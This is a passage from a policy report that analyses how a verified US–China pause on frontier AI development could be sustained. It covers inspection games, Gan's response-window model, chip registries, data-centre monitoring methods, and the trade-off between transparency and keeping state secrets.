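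The Shenzhen meeting also produced an understanding without such details. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither country can show that it has completed this step, so the understanding gives neither much reason to risk a larger one. A more useful next stage would be a jointly designed test of a few models, with a date for comparing results and a rule for what each side does if a model fails.

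## Setting the level of verification and the life of the agreement

A conditional pause and a staged agreement both hold only if each party finds out about a breach in time to respond. Inspectors cost money and cannot look everywhere at once, so the parties have to decide how much checking is enough. Game theorists began studying this problem for arms control in the early 1960s and found that even far from complete inspections can make cheating not worth the risk. A pause in AI development adds a difficulty, because the time available to respond can shrink while the pause lasts.

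### Why inspections should be random

Suppose countries A and B have agreed to pause, and A keeps its word. A can inspect B, but doing so lowers its own payoff by 0.1. With the payoffs from Gan's table, if B complies, each country gets 2.5, minus the 0.1 for A if it inspects. If B secretly advances and A inspects, A finds out in time and resumes development, which gives each country the race payoff of 1.0. If B secretly advances and A does not inspect, B gets 3.2 and A gets 0.6.

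The game's only equilibrium has both countries choosing their moves at random. If A always inspected, B would comply, and A could then gain 0.1 by not inspecting. If A never inspected, B would cheat by advancing, and A would do better to inspect. In equilibrium, A inspects 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent, of the time, which makes B indifferent between complying and cheating. B cheats 25 percent of the time, which makes A indifferent about inspecting, because an inspection takes 0.1 from A's payoff and is worth 0.4 if B is cheating (own arithmetic).

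This leaves A with an average of only 2.03, and a harsher punishment would not raise it. If B also had to pay a fine of 1 when caught, A would inspect only 22 percent of the time and B would still cheat 25 percent of the time, because B's rate of cheating depends on A's payoffs (own arithmetic).

A does better by committing to an inspection rate before B chooses. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966), the inspector announces its random plan in advance. The other side has already promised to comply, so it cannot openly threaten to break its word. If A commits to inspecting slightly more than 32 percent of the time, B prefers to comply and A gets about 2.47. B gets 2.5 with or without the commitment (own arithmetic). A publishes the odds of an inspection but not the dates, and B must be able to confirm that A sticks to those odds.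 The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats this kind of leadership as a natural part of inspection problems.

Many treaties allow only a limited number of inspections. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who can examine a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The inspected country may be able to count the inspections and wait until none are left. Suppose A has one inspection for two months, and B needs only one uninspected month for a breakout. A inspects in the first month with probability *p*. If B waits, it can cheat safely in the second month if A has used its inspection, so its expected payoff is 0.7*p*. If B cheats in the first month, its expected payoff is 0.7(1 − *p*) − 1.5*p*. These payoffs are equal when *p* = 0.7/2.9, or 24 percent. When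 A inspects with that probability, B complies in the first month and cheats in the second if A has used its inspection.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the general case. Applying his formula to Gan's payoffs, B gets a safe opportunity at some point in a twelve-month period with probability 78 percent if A has one inspection, 23 percent if it has four and 5 percent if it has six (own arithmetic). An annual quota is therefore a weak point even if the inspector uses it as well as possible. It would be better to draw lots every month regardless of past visits, so that B learns nothing from having just had an inspection.

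Checks also deter cheating better if the inspected country cannot tell when they take place. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes a facility that has one interim check during the year and a thorough inspection at the end. The gain from cheating grows with the time until detection. If the facility's operator can see the interim check, it can start cheating immediately afterwards, and the penalty for being caught must exceed half the value of a full year of cheating to deter it. If the operator cannot see the check, a penalty of 37 percent of that value is enough. These figures were calculated for this report from Avenhaus's formulas and assume that the check makes no errors. Unseen monitoring can therefore deter cheating with a smaller penalty than a visit by a team of inspectors.

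Finding a violation is useful only if there is still time to act. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) introduced a "critical time" into these models, the time within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. Gan applies the same idea to AI with a response window, whose length he derives from how fast a follower can catch up.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

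In Gan's game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, and the follower either accepts or refuses, which leads to a race. If the follower accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring in advance and then decide simultaneously whether to pause or secretly advance. If only one advances, evidence turns up at random, at an average rate of *m* findings per month. A finding counts only if it arrives within the response window, *w*, in which case the other country can resume development and turn the secret advance into an ordinary race.

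The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Let *C* be the payoff from joint restraint, *T* the payoff from a breakout that nobody answers and *R* the payoff from a race. A country complies if

*C* ≥ e^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R*.

Solving for *m* gives the deterrence condition:

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*.

With the running numbers, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, so a window of 12 months requires 0.032 findings per month. At that rate a finding takes 31 months on average, and the chance of one within the window is 32 percent. This is enough because a country whose violation is found within the window loses 1.5 compared with joint restraint, while one whose violation is not found gains only 0.7. Avenhaus's older treaty model gives the same threshold. In that model, a state complies if the chance of detection exceeds *d*/(*b* + *d*),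 where *d* is the gain from an undetected violation and *b* the loss from a detected one. Here that is 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent (own arithmetic).

The countries also have to be willing to pay. If each unit of *m* costs a country η, it will accept the agreement only if the cost is no more than it gains from joint restraint:

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / η.

This is the participation condition. Gan sets η at 27, which puts the ceiling at 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. The 0.032 needed for deterrence is below the ceiling, so an agreement is possible. Verification at that level reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, leaving 1.64, compared with 1.0 from a race.

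Both conditions must hold for both countries. The country that is harder to deter determines the minimum level of monitoring, and the country with less to gain per unit of cost determines the maximum. Gan chose the figure of 27 for illustration, not from the price of any real inspection system. If the figure were above 47, the agreement could not begin.

### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

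At the deterrence threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The monitoring works by making a breakout unattractive, but does little to stop a government that misjudges the odds or wants control more than its rival believes.

Preventing a breakout costs much more. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent over a 12-month window requires ln(10)/12, or 0.19, findings per month. That would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what joint restraint is worth to it. Even at the ceiling of 0.056 findings per month, a breakout would succeed 51 percent of the time. Meeting the 10 percent standard would be worthwhile only if monitoring cost less than 7.8 per unit instead of 27 (own arithmetic).

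Uncertainty about the rival's motives quickly eliminates the margin between the two conditions. A country that valued strategic control at 8 instead of 4 would comply only if the chance of detection were at least 50 percent. If its rival still valued control at 4 and would give up no more than before, the window would have to last 12.5 months, so the agreement would fail from the start (own arithmetic).

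Monitoring also does not remove the equilibrium in which both countries advance. If A expects B to advance despite the agreement, A does better by advancing too. Enough monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each country does better by complying if it is confident enough that the other will comply. Gan assumes that the countries choose the lowest level of monitoring that deters advancing. At that level, a country gains nothing by complying even when it is certain that its rival will comply, so with any doubt it does better by advancing. The table shows how confident a country must be in its rival's compliance at the start of the pause for each level of monitoring (own calculations).

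| Findings per month | Cost to each country | Chance of detection | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 0.86 | 32% | 100% |
| 0.040 | 1.08 | 38% | 64% |
| 0.050 | 1.35 | 45% | 43% |
| 0.056 | 1.50 | 49% | 36% |

The lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, 0.032, is a poor choice for rivals that distrust each other, because it requires each to be certain of the other's restraint. Raising monitoring to 0.040 lowers each country's payoff by another 0.22 but reduces the necessary confidence to about two thirds. The agreement tolerates the most doubt at 0.056, but monitoring at that level uses up the whole gain from joint restraint, so the countries would no longer have a reason to sign.

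### The agreement clock

Gan's follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because most of its initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows and there is less left to learn. If the follower's own research keeps a constant speed, the catch-up time is

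ln(1 + *u*) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. When *u* is about 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the original lead.

This gives the leader time to respond, but that time shrinks as the pause goes on. Both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret programme launched a year into the pause therefore starts from the same capability as one launched on the first day, but with twice the research capacity. An observer comparing the two countries' best AI systems would see no change, because both are paused.

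| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The shortest workable window is the one at which the monitoring needed for deterrence equals the participation ceiling. In the baseline, this is 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause, a decline Gan calls the agreement clock, and reaches that length at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but the burden on each country would outweigh the agreement's value.

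A treaty that required detection within a year would work at the start of the pause but fail later. If the follower began a secret programme at month 12, inspectors who found it ten months later would have met the deadline, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader. The treaty therefore has to shorten the deadline on a schedule.

Restarting also takes time, and each month of delay shortens the response window by a month. The next table shows how this and other changes affect the last month in which the agreement is supportable, assuming a planned pause of 36 months.

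| Change from the baseline | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | None |

Keeping staff, chips and power ready for a restart could therefore be as valuable as better inspections. But it would also make it easier for a country to break out of the agreement, an effect that Gan's model does not include.

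Under matched safety research, the follower commits to as much safety work as the leader and lets inspectors verify it. Gan assumes that the follower would otherwise accumulate safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. The commitment lapses if either country breaks the agreement, so it makes joint restraint safer without improving the payoff from a breakout. Countries therefore have less reason to cheat and will accept higher monitoring costs. In the game, the risk under joint restraint falls from 10 to 6.8 percent, the payoff rises from 2.5 to 2.6, and the shortest workable window falls to 5.4 months. The commitment still extends the agreement if verifying the safety work raises monitoring costs by less than 27 percent.

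The extra 6.6 months depend on how Gan applies a simulation result to the game. In the simulations, matched research lowers the risk of a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. He applies the same proportional cut, about a third, to the game's assumed 10 percent risk. If he had subtracted the same 0.7 percentage points, the gain would have been only about a month and a half (own arithmetic). The proposal is still attractive because it makes AI safer and rewards compliance, but 25.5 months is an optimistic estimate of how long the agreement would last.

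### How long a pause could last

A pause with a scheduled restart can hold past the last supportable month, because a breakout shortly before the restart comes too late to succeed. In the baseline, the last supportable month is 18.9, when the follower would need 6.9 months to complete a breakout. If the pause ends no more than 6.9 months later, a breakout is never both feasible and too hard to deter. The longest such pause is about 26 months (own arithmetic).

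In Gan's baseline, a two-year pause would therefore hold throughout. A three-year pause would be vulnerable from month 18.9 until about month 31.8, when the scheduled restart is again close enough to protect the leader. Even in Gan's more favourable simulations, the third year lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 7 to 2.3 percent and makes the agreement much harder to sustain.

The countries could not avoid this by signing a two-year agreement and renewing it for a third year. At month 24 the catch-up time is 5.7 months, too short for a new agreement on the same terms. They would need cheaper monitoring, a larger gain from restraint or some other protection before the renewal date.

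The five-year pause in Plan A is well beyond these limits. Even at half the baseline monitoring cost, the window would become too short after about three years (extrapolated here from Gan's equations). His dates do not transfer directly to Plan A, because his calculations start the pause when AI first automates machine learning engineering, and Plan A's pause would start later. But Plan A would still need an account of how its monitoring or other safeguards will improve as computing power grows over the five years.

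The most direct remedy would be to limit the growth of computing power, which Gan takes as given. In his equations, if the follower's research capacity stopped growing, its catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause. A cap on installed chips would therefore protect the agreement even if the chips were not running any forbidden training. It would also be costly, because companies use the same chips to serve customers.

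Slowing the spread of knowledge would also help. Halving the diffusion rate lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it from 12 to 13.3. However, the follower may not accept an agreement that only strengthens the leader's security, because the follower's own gain must also cover the cost of monitoring.

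A deadline based on the response window does not reflect whether AI would be safe to develop again. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it remains unclear which conditions should determine when countries relax such limits. Gan's result makes that question more pressing, because an agreement might stop being sustainable before its safety goals are met. The parties could review the remaining danger and the response window on the same dates, and agree beforehand what to do if the window becomes too short while development is still dangerous.

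### Rivals that are closer together

A six-month lead lasts 12 months only because the follower depends so heavily on the leader's knowledge. A follower that does more of its own research catches up sooner, because that research does not slow as the gap closes. If two countries are equally capable, neither has a lead to protect it, and a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. Gan then assumes that a breakout succeeds only once the cheater's progress equals what a given number of months of full-speed development would produce from the start.

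| Relationship between the countries | Response window at the start in months | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of its initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| The same lag, 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| The same lag, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| The same lag, no diffusion | 6.0 | None |
| The same lag, no diffusion and equal computing power | 4.4 | None |
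| Equal countries, decisive lead of 9 months | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Equal countries, decisive lead of 12 months | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal countries, decisive lead of 18 months | 18.0 | 22.8 |

The window shrinks faster for equal countries than for the leader in the baseline, even if the two windows start at the same length. If a 12-month lead is decisive, a secret programme needs 12 months to gain it at the start of the pause, 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 months after two. The baseline figures after one and two years are 8.6 and 5.7 months. The window shrinks faster because an equal rival's secret programme runs entirely on its own research, which growing computing power accelerates, while a follower that relies on diffusion benefits less from new chips.

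Cheaper monitoring matters most in these cases. At half the baseline cost, the shortest workable window is 3.4 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up, so even it could enter an agreement at that cost, though not at the full baseline cost.

Unequal stakes can shorten the agreement too. In Gan's baseline, each country would get half of strategic control in a race. If the leader would get 55 percent, the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8, and at 60 percent it falls to 2.9. The follower's share under joint restraint also shrinks, so it gains less from the agreement, while a successful breakout would still give it everything. If the follower expected 55 percent, the agreement would last until month 25.7. A leader might therefore extend the agreement by offering the follower a larger share of the benefits of restraint.

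A large lead gives time to respond to cheating, but if it also means the leader would win most of the control in a race, the follower has more reason to cheat. Gan varies the lead and the shares of control separately, so his tables do not show which effect would be stronger.

The follower also has to worry about a secret advance by the leader. The baseline fixes the response window for such an advance at 12 months throughout the pause, even though the leader's computing power grows too. If this window shrinks as it does between equal countries, and 12 months of progress is decisive, the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 12.4. The baseline figure of 18.9 is correct only if the leader's breakout would need at least 15.5 months of full-speed progress to succeed.

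### When the danger is greater or smaller

In Gan's simulations, racing from the start carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe and completing a three-year pause carries a 2.3 percent risk, compared with 40 and 10 percent in the payoff table. The greater danger of racing doesn't necessarily make an agreement easier to sustain, because it gives the countries more to gain from the agreement but also undermines the threat that deters cheating.

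A country that discovers a breakout will resume development only if

(1 − *p*₂) × *χZ* > *c* − *d* + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × *Y*.

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the risks when one and two countries advance, *χZ* is the value of the country's share of control, *Y* is the value of survival apart from control, and *c* − *d* is the extra cost of advancing. With a race risk of 80 percent, the left side is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, while the extra cost alone is 0.6. The country would therefore rather wait, and its rival knows this. With Gan's values for control and cost, resuming can be worthwhile only if the race risk is below 70 percent (own arithmetic). At higher risks, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout.

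Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to resume racing eventually becomes credible. Gan finds that this happens after 6.1 months, and that at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement can then be sustained until month 10.4. For the first six months, the countries would need protection that does not depend on a threat to race, such as a deposit or hardware that blocks unauthorised training. They could also do the safety research before the pause, although development would continue in the meantime.

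Less danger does not solve the problem either. If full-speed development by one country carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, a race between the two carries a 28 percent probability. The threat to resume is then credible from the first day, but the countries gain little from restraint, so the agreement is supportable only until month 0.1. At half the monitoring cost, it lasts until month 5.3. The 18.9 months in the baseline therefore depend on danger that is high enough to make restraint valuable but low enough to make the threat to race credible.

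### How far to trust the dates

Gan's dates depend on assumed payoffs, and he does not present them as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Governments in his model decide at each review date without anticipating later ones. Repeated renewal could strengthen an agreement, because each country would have future cooperation to lose.

Knowing that the agreement will stop working at month 18.9 could also weaken it, because both countries may value it less from the start. If this reduces the gain from joint restraint by more than about 16 percent while the payoff from a breakout stays the same, the agreement fails even with the full 12-month window (own arithmetic). This is another form of the unravelling problem in staged agreements, and a reason to choose a pause that ends before month 18.9.

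The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, a monitoring system may raise false alarms, and a country may hide what it has found to protect its sources. A country may also be unsure of its rival's capability, and then it cannot calculate the response window precisely.

The definition of a successful breakout matters even more. Gan treats the follower as successful once it overtakes the paused leader. But in his calibration, if the follower advances secretly from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still completes the transition to the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed, and once the follower is ahead, it has no one left to learn from. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing from a breakout and the leader would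 not need to deter it. The clock matters if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance if the follower can use it to launch a cyberattack or demand concessions before the leader recovers.

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a preprint by a single author, Gan. He discloses that Anthropic's Claude, working under his direction, helped with the algebra, programmed the calibration and simulations, and edited the text. He says he checked all the output. Readers can verify the deterrence and participation conditions by hand, and older inspection models support the 32 percent figure. The catch-up times, on which every date depends, are harder to check because they come from the simulation code. Independently reproducing those simulations would be more useful than checking the algebra again.

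## What AI verification can detect and what it reveals

Gan reduces verification to one number, the average rate of findings per month, and chooses its cost for illustration. To replace those choices with evidence, a modeller needs to estimate how likely inspectors are to notice a breach, how long they take, what their equipment costs and how much the inspected country reveals by admitting them. The evidence consists mainly of design studies and expert judgement, because nobody can measure the detection rate of equipment that does not exist yet.

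Much of the evidence in this section comes from two studies published in July 2025. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to work out what a complete verification system would contain. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) ask which kinds of agreement states could verify, and when.

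### Four checks and the weakest one

A pause is one of the harder promises to verify, because inspectors have to establish that something did not happen anywhere. Baker and colleagues assume that each country declares its large AI computing sites and what it uses them for. Inspectors then check four things:

- The declared training runs and other uses took place as described.
- The models, data and code involved comply with the rules.
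- Known data centres are not doing large amounts of undeclared work.
- The country has no hidden data centres.

A country that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of breaches in known data centres but only 20 percent in hidden ones, the modeller should use 20 percent, which is below the 32 percent needed for deterrence in Gan's baseline.

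Combining independent methods raises the chance of detecting a breach in time. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could each, in principle, cover all four checks: security features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. If the layers were fully independent, each would need only a 6 percent chance of catching a breach within the response window to give a combined chance of 32 percent. To limit a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent, each layer would need a 32 percent chance of catching it (own arithmetic). Real layers would need higher chances because they aren't fully independent. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence all depend partly on what people in the same project know or disclose.

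These methods apply to large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as those that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Smaller experiments would mostly go unnoticed.

### Finding the chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Inspectors could then follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, which would reveal whether large numbers had gone missing.

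Inspectors can detect a breach by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has moved 8,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors count any missing chip as a breach, 48 random checks give them a 32 percent chance of discovering it, and 373 give them a 95 percent chance (own arithmetic). The calculation covers only registered chips. If a country stockpiled chips before the registry began, inspectors need some other way to find them.

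As chips and algorithms improve, a secret project also needs fewer chips. If that number halved every year, a project that needs 8,000 chips today would need 1,000 after three years, and inspectors would need 383 checks instead of 48 for the same 32 percent chance of detecting it (own arithmetic). Baker and colleagues conclude that no system can permanently prevent a particular capability from spreading. Verification therefore weakens during a pause because the response window shrinks, as Gan shows, and because there is less to find.

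Visitors to a data centre can count its chips and confirm that monitoring devices are in place and intact, but they cannot tell from this what the chips are computing. According to Harack and colleagues, satellites and intelligence agencies can show broadly how a rival is investing in computing and electric power, but not reliably how it uses them.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would have few links to the wider economy, and that verification has historically worked under those conditions. Those conditions may hold for a dedicated state programme, but they hold less well for a pause that covers commercial laboratories, whose chips can both train new models and serve customers.

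### Checking what known chips are doing

Power meters would detect most large breaches of a pause that required data centres to shut down. If the data centres stayed open for customers, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training.

Power and temperature sensors help analysts compare a site's physical activity with its declared work. Undeclared computing would make permitted jobs run unexpectedly slowly or raise electricity use above what those jobs required. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, and analysts would look for differences between the sample and the declared job.

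Training records could confirm that a model came from the declared training run. The developer hands over its code, data and intermediate results, and trusted computers rerun random segments to check whether the results approximately match. This method suits a limit on the size of training runs, but inspectors need another method to detect undeclared runs.

Features inside the chips could provide the most detail. For each job, a chip could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a model. The underlying technology is confidential computing, which lets parties run an agreed program on secret data without seeing the data. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have released or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that security features in the current and next generations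 of chips will be robust enough for verification between hostile states.

| Method | What it could detect during a pause or limit | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counts | Missing chips, and so a possible hidden site | A basic version could grow fairly quickly |
| Data-centre visits | Wrong chip counts, missing or damaged monitors | Familiar from arms control |
| Power and other sensors | Large undeclared use of known chips | Sensors and analysis need development |
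| Network taps | Work that does not match its declaration | Devices and analysis need development |
| Rerun training records | False claims about how a model was trained | Methods exist, important tests unsolved |
| On-chip certificates | Forbidden or undeclared jobs, in detail | Limited versions exist, security too weak |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | Could start soon, effectiveness unclear |
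| National intelligence | Large construction, sometimes secret projects | In use, effectiveness unclear |

### How long the tools will take

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computations today but could do so after five years of serious effort. In one of their schemes, each data centre would have simple monitoring hardware, and a shared data centre, checked by both sides, would analyse the results without exposing secrets. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and the treaty covers even secret military and intelligence uses. States might be able to verify a less demanding agreement sooner.

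They are much less hopeful about rules for AI-enabled weapons, whose verifiability they rate as very limited today and still limited after five years of work. This suggests that the understanding on human control that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen would be hard to verify.

Sixteen months after the Oxford report, verification tools were still at different stages of development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, divides them into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. It states that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. The American think tank IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures. A serious five-year programme that began in 2027 would finish around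 2032, too late for Plan A's agreement in 2029 but before its pause in 2035.

Once the tools exist, inspectors still need time to turn a suspicious reading into a usable finding, and each month of analysis shortens the response window by a month. In Gan's baseline, the window starts at 12.0 months and must be at least 6.9, so analysis can take no more than 5.1 months at first. A year into the pause, the limit is 1.7 months (own arithmetic). Running the four checks in parallel would help, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

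Cost estimates are incomplete too. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, but Nvidia shipped roughly that many to data centres in 2023 alone. Some network taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, which would avoid that expense, although the analysis would probably need separate trusted computers.

### Why openness can prevent an agreement

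In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is difficult because an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose secrets that weaken the other. Money has rarely been the main obstacle, in their view, since inspections typically cost a negligible amount compared with arming or fighting.

Their model has an inspecting state and a state that might secretly arm. A secret effort succeeds in each period with probability λ. If it fails, the inspecting state detects it with probability τ. Let *S* be the joint gain from an agreement, *G* the benefit of arming successfully rather than facing punishment, and *k* the cost of trying. Ignoring the discount on later payoffs, an agreement can deter cheating if

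[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the largest reward that the inspecting state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses it. If λ is 0.1, *S* is 2, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.2, inspectors must detect at least 33 percent of failed attempts. If *G* rises to 15, the minimum rises to 61 percent (own arithmetic). Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

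Openness also has a maximum, called the security requirement. The more the inspecting state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, so it may be tempted to abandon the agreement and use its new knowledge. The inspected state can also expel the inspectors and arm openly. An agreement holds only if its total value is enough to give each state at least what it would get from these alternatives. If the maximum openness is lower than the minimum, no agreement is possible.

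In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the states would always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, and would never need perfect monitoring. An appendix shows that the main results still hold when both states can arm. Their evidence comes from Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 percent of global arming over two centuries. Iraq, for example, obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to overthrow its regime, not because it had weapons to hide.

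Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets to be worst when a forbidden activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or similar to civilian work, and when other secrets are kept in the same places. AI training looks favourable in size and duration, since it needs thousands of chips for months. It looks unfavourable in other ways, because data centres also do ordinary commercial work and hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a rival could copy and use. Declaring who owns which chips reveals much less than declaring how they are used.

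This is another argument for capping computing power during a pause. Outsiders can observe investment in computing and electricity, so two countries could check each other's compliance with a cap while revealing little about their models. These checks would not show how existing chips were being used.

Confidential verification tries to check compliance while revealing less sensitive information. For example, a trusted computer could examine a model and report only whether it complied. Some technical information may also be less sensitive than governments assume. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand general measures of AI progress, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance. That argument does not apply to model weights or military uses.

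### Adding the loss of secrets to Gan's model

Gan's participation condition counts only what monitoring costs. Suppose each unit of monitoring, *m*, also exposes secrets worth *s* to the country under inspection. The condition becomes

(η + *s*) × *m* ≤ *C* − *R*,

where η is 27 and *C* − *R* is 1.5, as in Gan's baseline. The deterrence condition stays the same, so each additional loss lowers the most monitoring a country will accept without reducing the amount it needs. The table assumes equal losses for both countries, and its dates are interpolated from Gan's catch-up times (own arithmetic).

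| Secrets lost per unit of monitoring, *s* | Loss at the start of the pause | Shortest workable window in months | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 8.2 | about 14 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 9.4 | about 9 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 12.0 | about 0 |

A loss of 0.64 is 16 percent of the value that Gan gives to complete strategic control. If either country loses more than that in secrets exposed by inspections, the agreement fails on the first day. However, if Coe and Vaynman are right that inspection budgets hardly matter, a financial cost of 27 is far too high, and the countries could tolerate a larger loss of secrets. With no financial cost, the limit on that loss would be 1.5, the whole gain from joint restraint.

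Exposed secrets can also increase the monitoring needed, because a country that has learned a rival's weaknesses may gain more from a breakout. Suppose this extra gain grows in proportion to monitoring. At 0.056 findings per month, the most the countries would pay for in Gan's baseline, deterrence fails if inspections add more than 0.72 to the payoff from an unanswered breakout. Less monitoring would not help, because the chance of detection would fall faster than the temptation to break out (own arithmetic). Both effects are reasons to spend on confidential methods even if they detect no more than ordinary inspections.

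### When knowing a rival's position raises the risk

Inspectors who reveal no exploitable secret may still reveal how far a country has progressed. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, whether revealing this makes a race safer depends on how decisive the race is. A race is always at least as safe when states do not know even their own capability as when each knows only its own, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind is reluctant to cut corners.

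In the paper's main illustration, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and losing to a rival is 90 percent as bad as a disaster. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, and a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time (own arithmetic).

When decisiveness is high, the danger comes from learning that the race is close. If the better performer always wins, a leader that knows it is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 11 percent. With a lead of 0.5, it chooses 56 percent, and with a lead of 0.9 or more, it takes every precaution (calculated here from the model's formulas). When luck matters more, cutting safety raises the odds of winning less, so even close rivals are more careful.

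Disclosure therefore helps when it shows that rivals are far apart or when small leads do not decide the race, but it does harm when it shows that rivals are close and a small lead would probably be decisive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches the same conclusion, except for highly rivalrous races in which cutting corners nearly guarantees victory.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961, when the United States learned its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. Sputnik, however, publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites, which led the United States to speed up. These cases illustrate the model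 but do not test it, since many other things influenced both races.

Unlike the racing states in this model, parties to a pause have agreed to stop, so a finding that they are close matters mainly because it makes a breakout more tempting and would make a race more dangerous if the pause ended. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting compliance without ranking the countries. But Gan's response window depends on the gap between the countries, so a treaty that adjusts its deadlines to that gap will still reveal something about it.

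### Evidence for a modeller

| Parameter | Best evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | Baker and colleagues' weakest-check rule, plus sampling arithmetic for registered chips | Very high: many tools are unbuilt or untested, and sampling misses unregistered chips |
| Smallest detectable breach | Baker and colleagues: thousands of chips over several months | High: better chips and algorithms make breaches smaller |
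| Delay before a usable finding | Gan's baseline allows 5.1 months at the start and 1.7 after a year | Very high: these are limits, not measured inspection times |
| Time until tools are ready | Harack and colleagues: five years of serious effort for data-centre rules | High: an expert judgement that depends on funding and politics |
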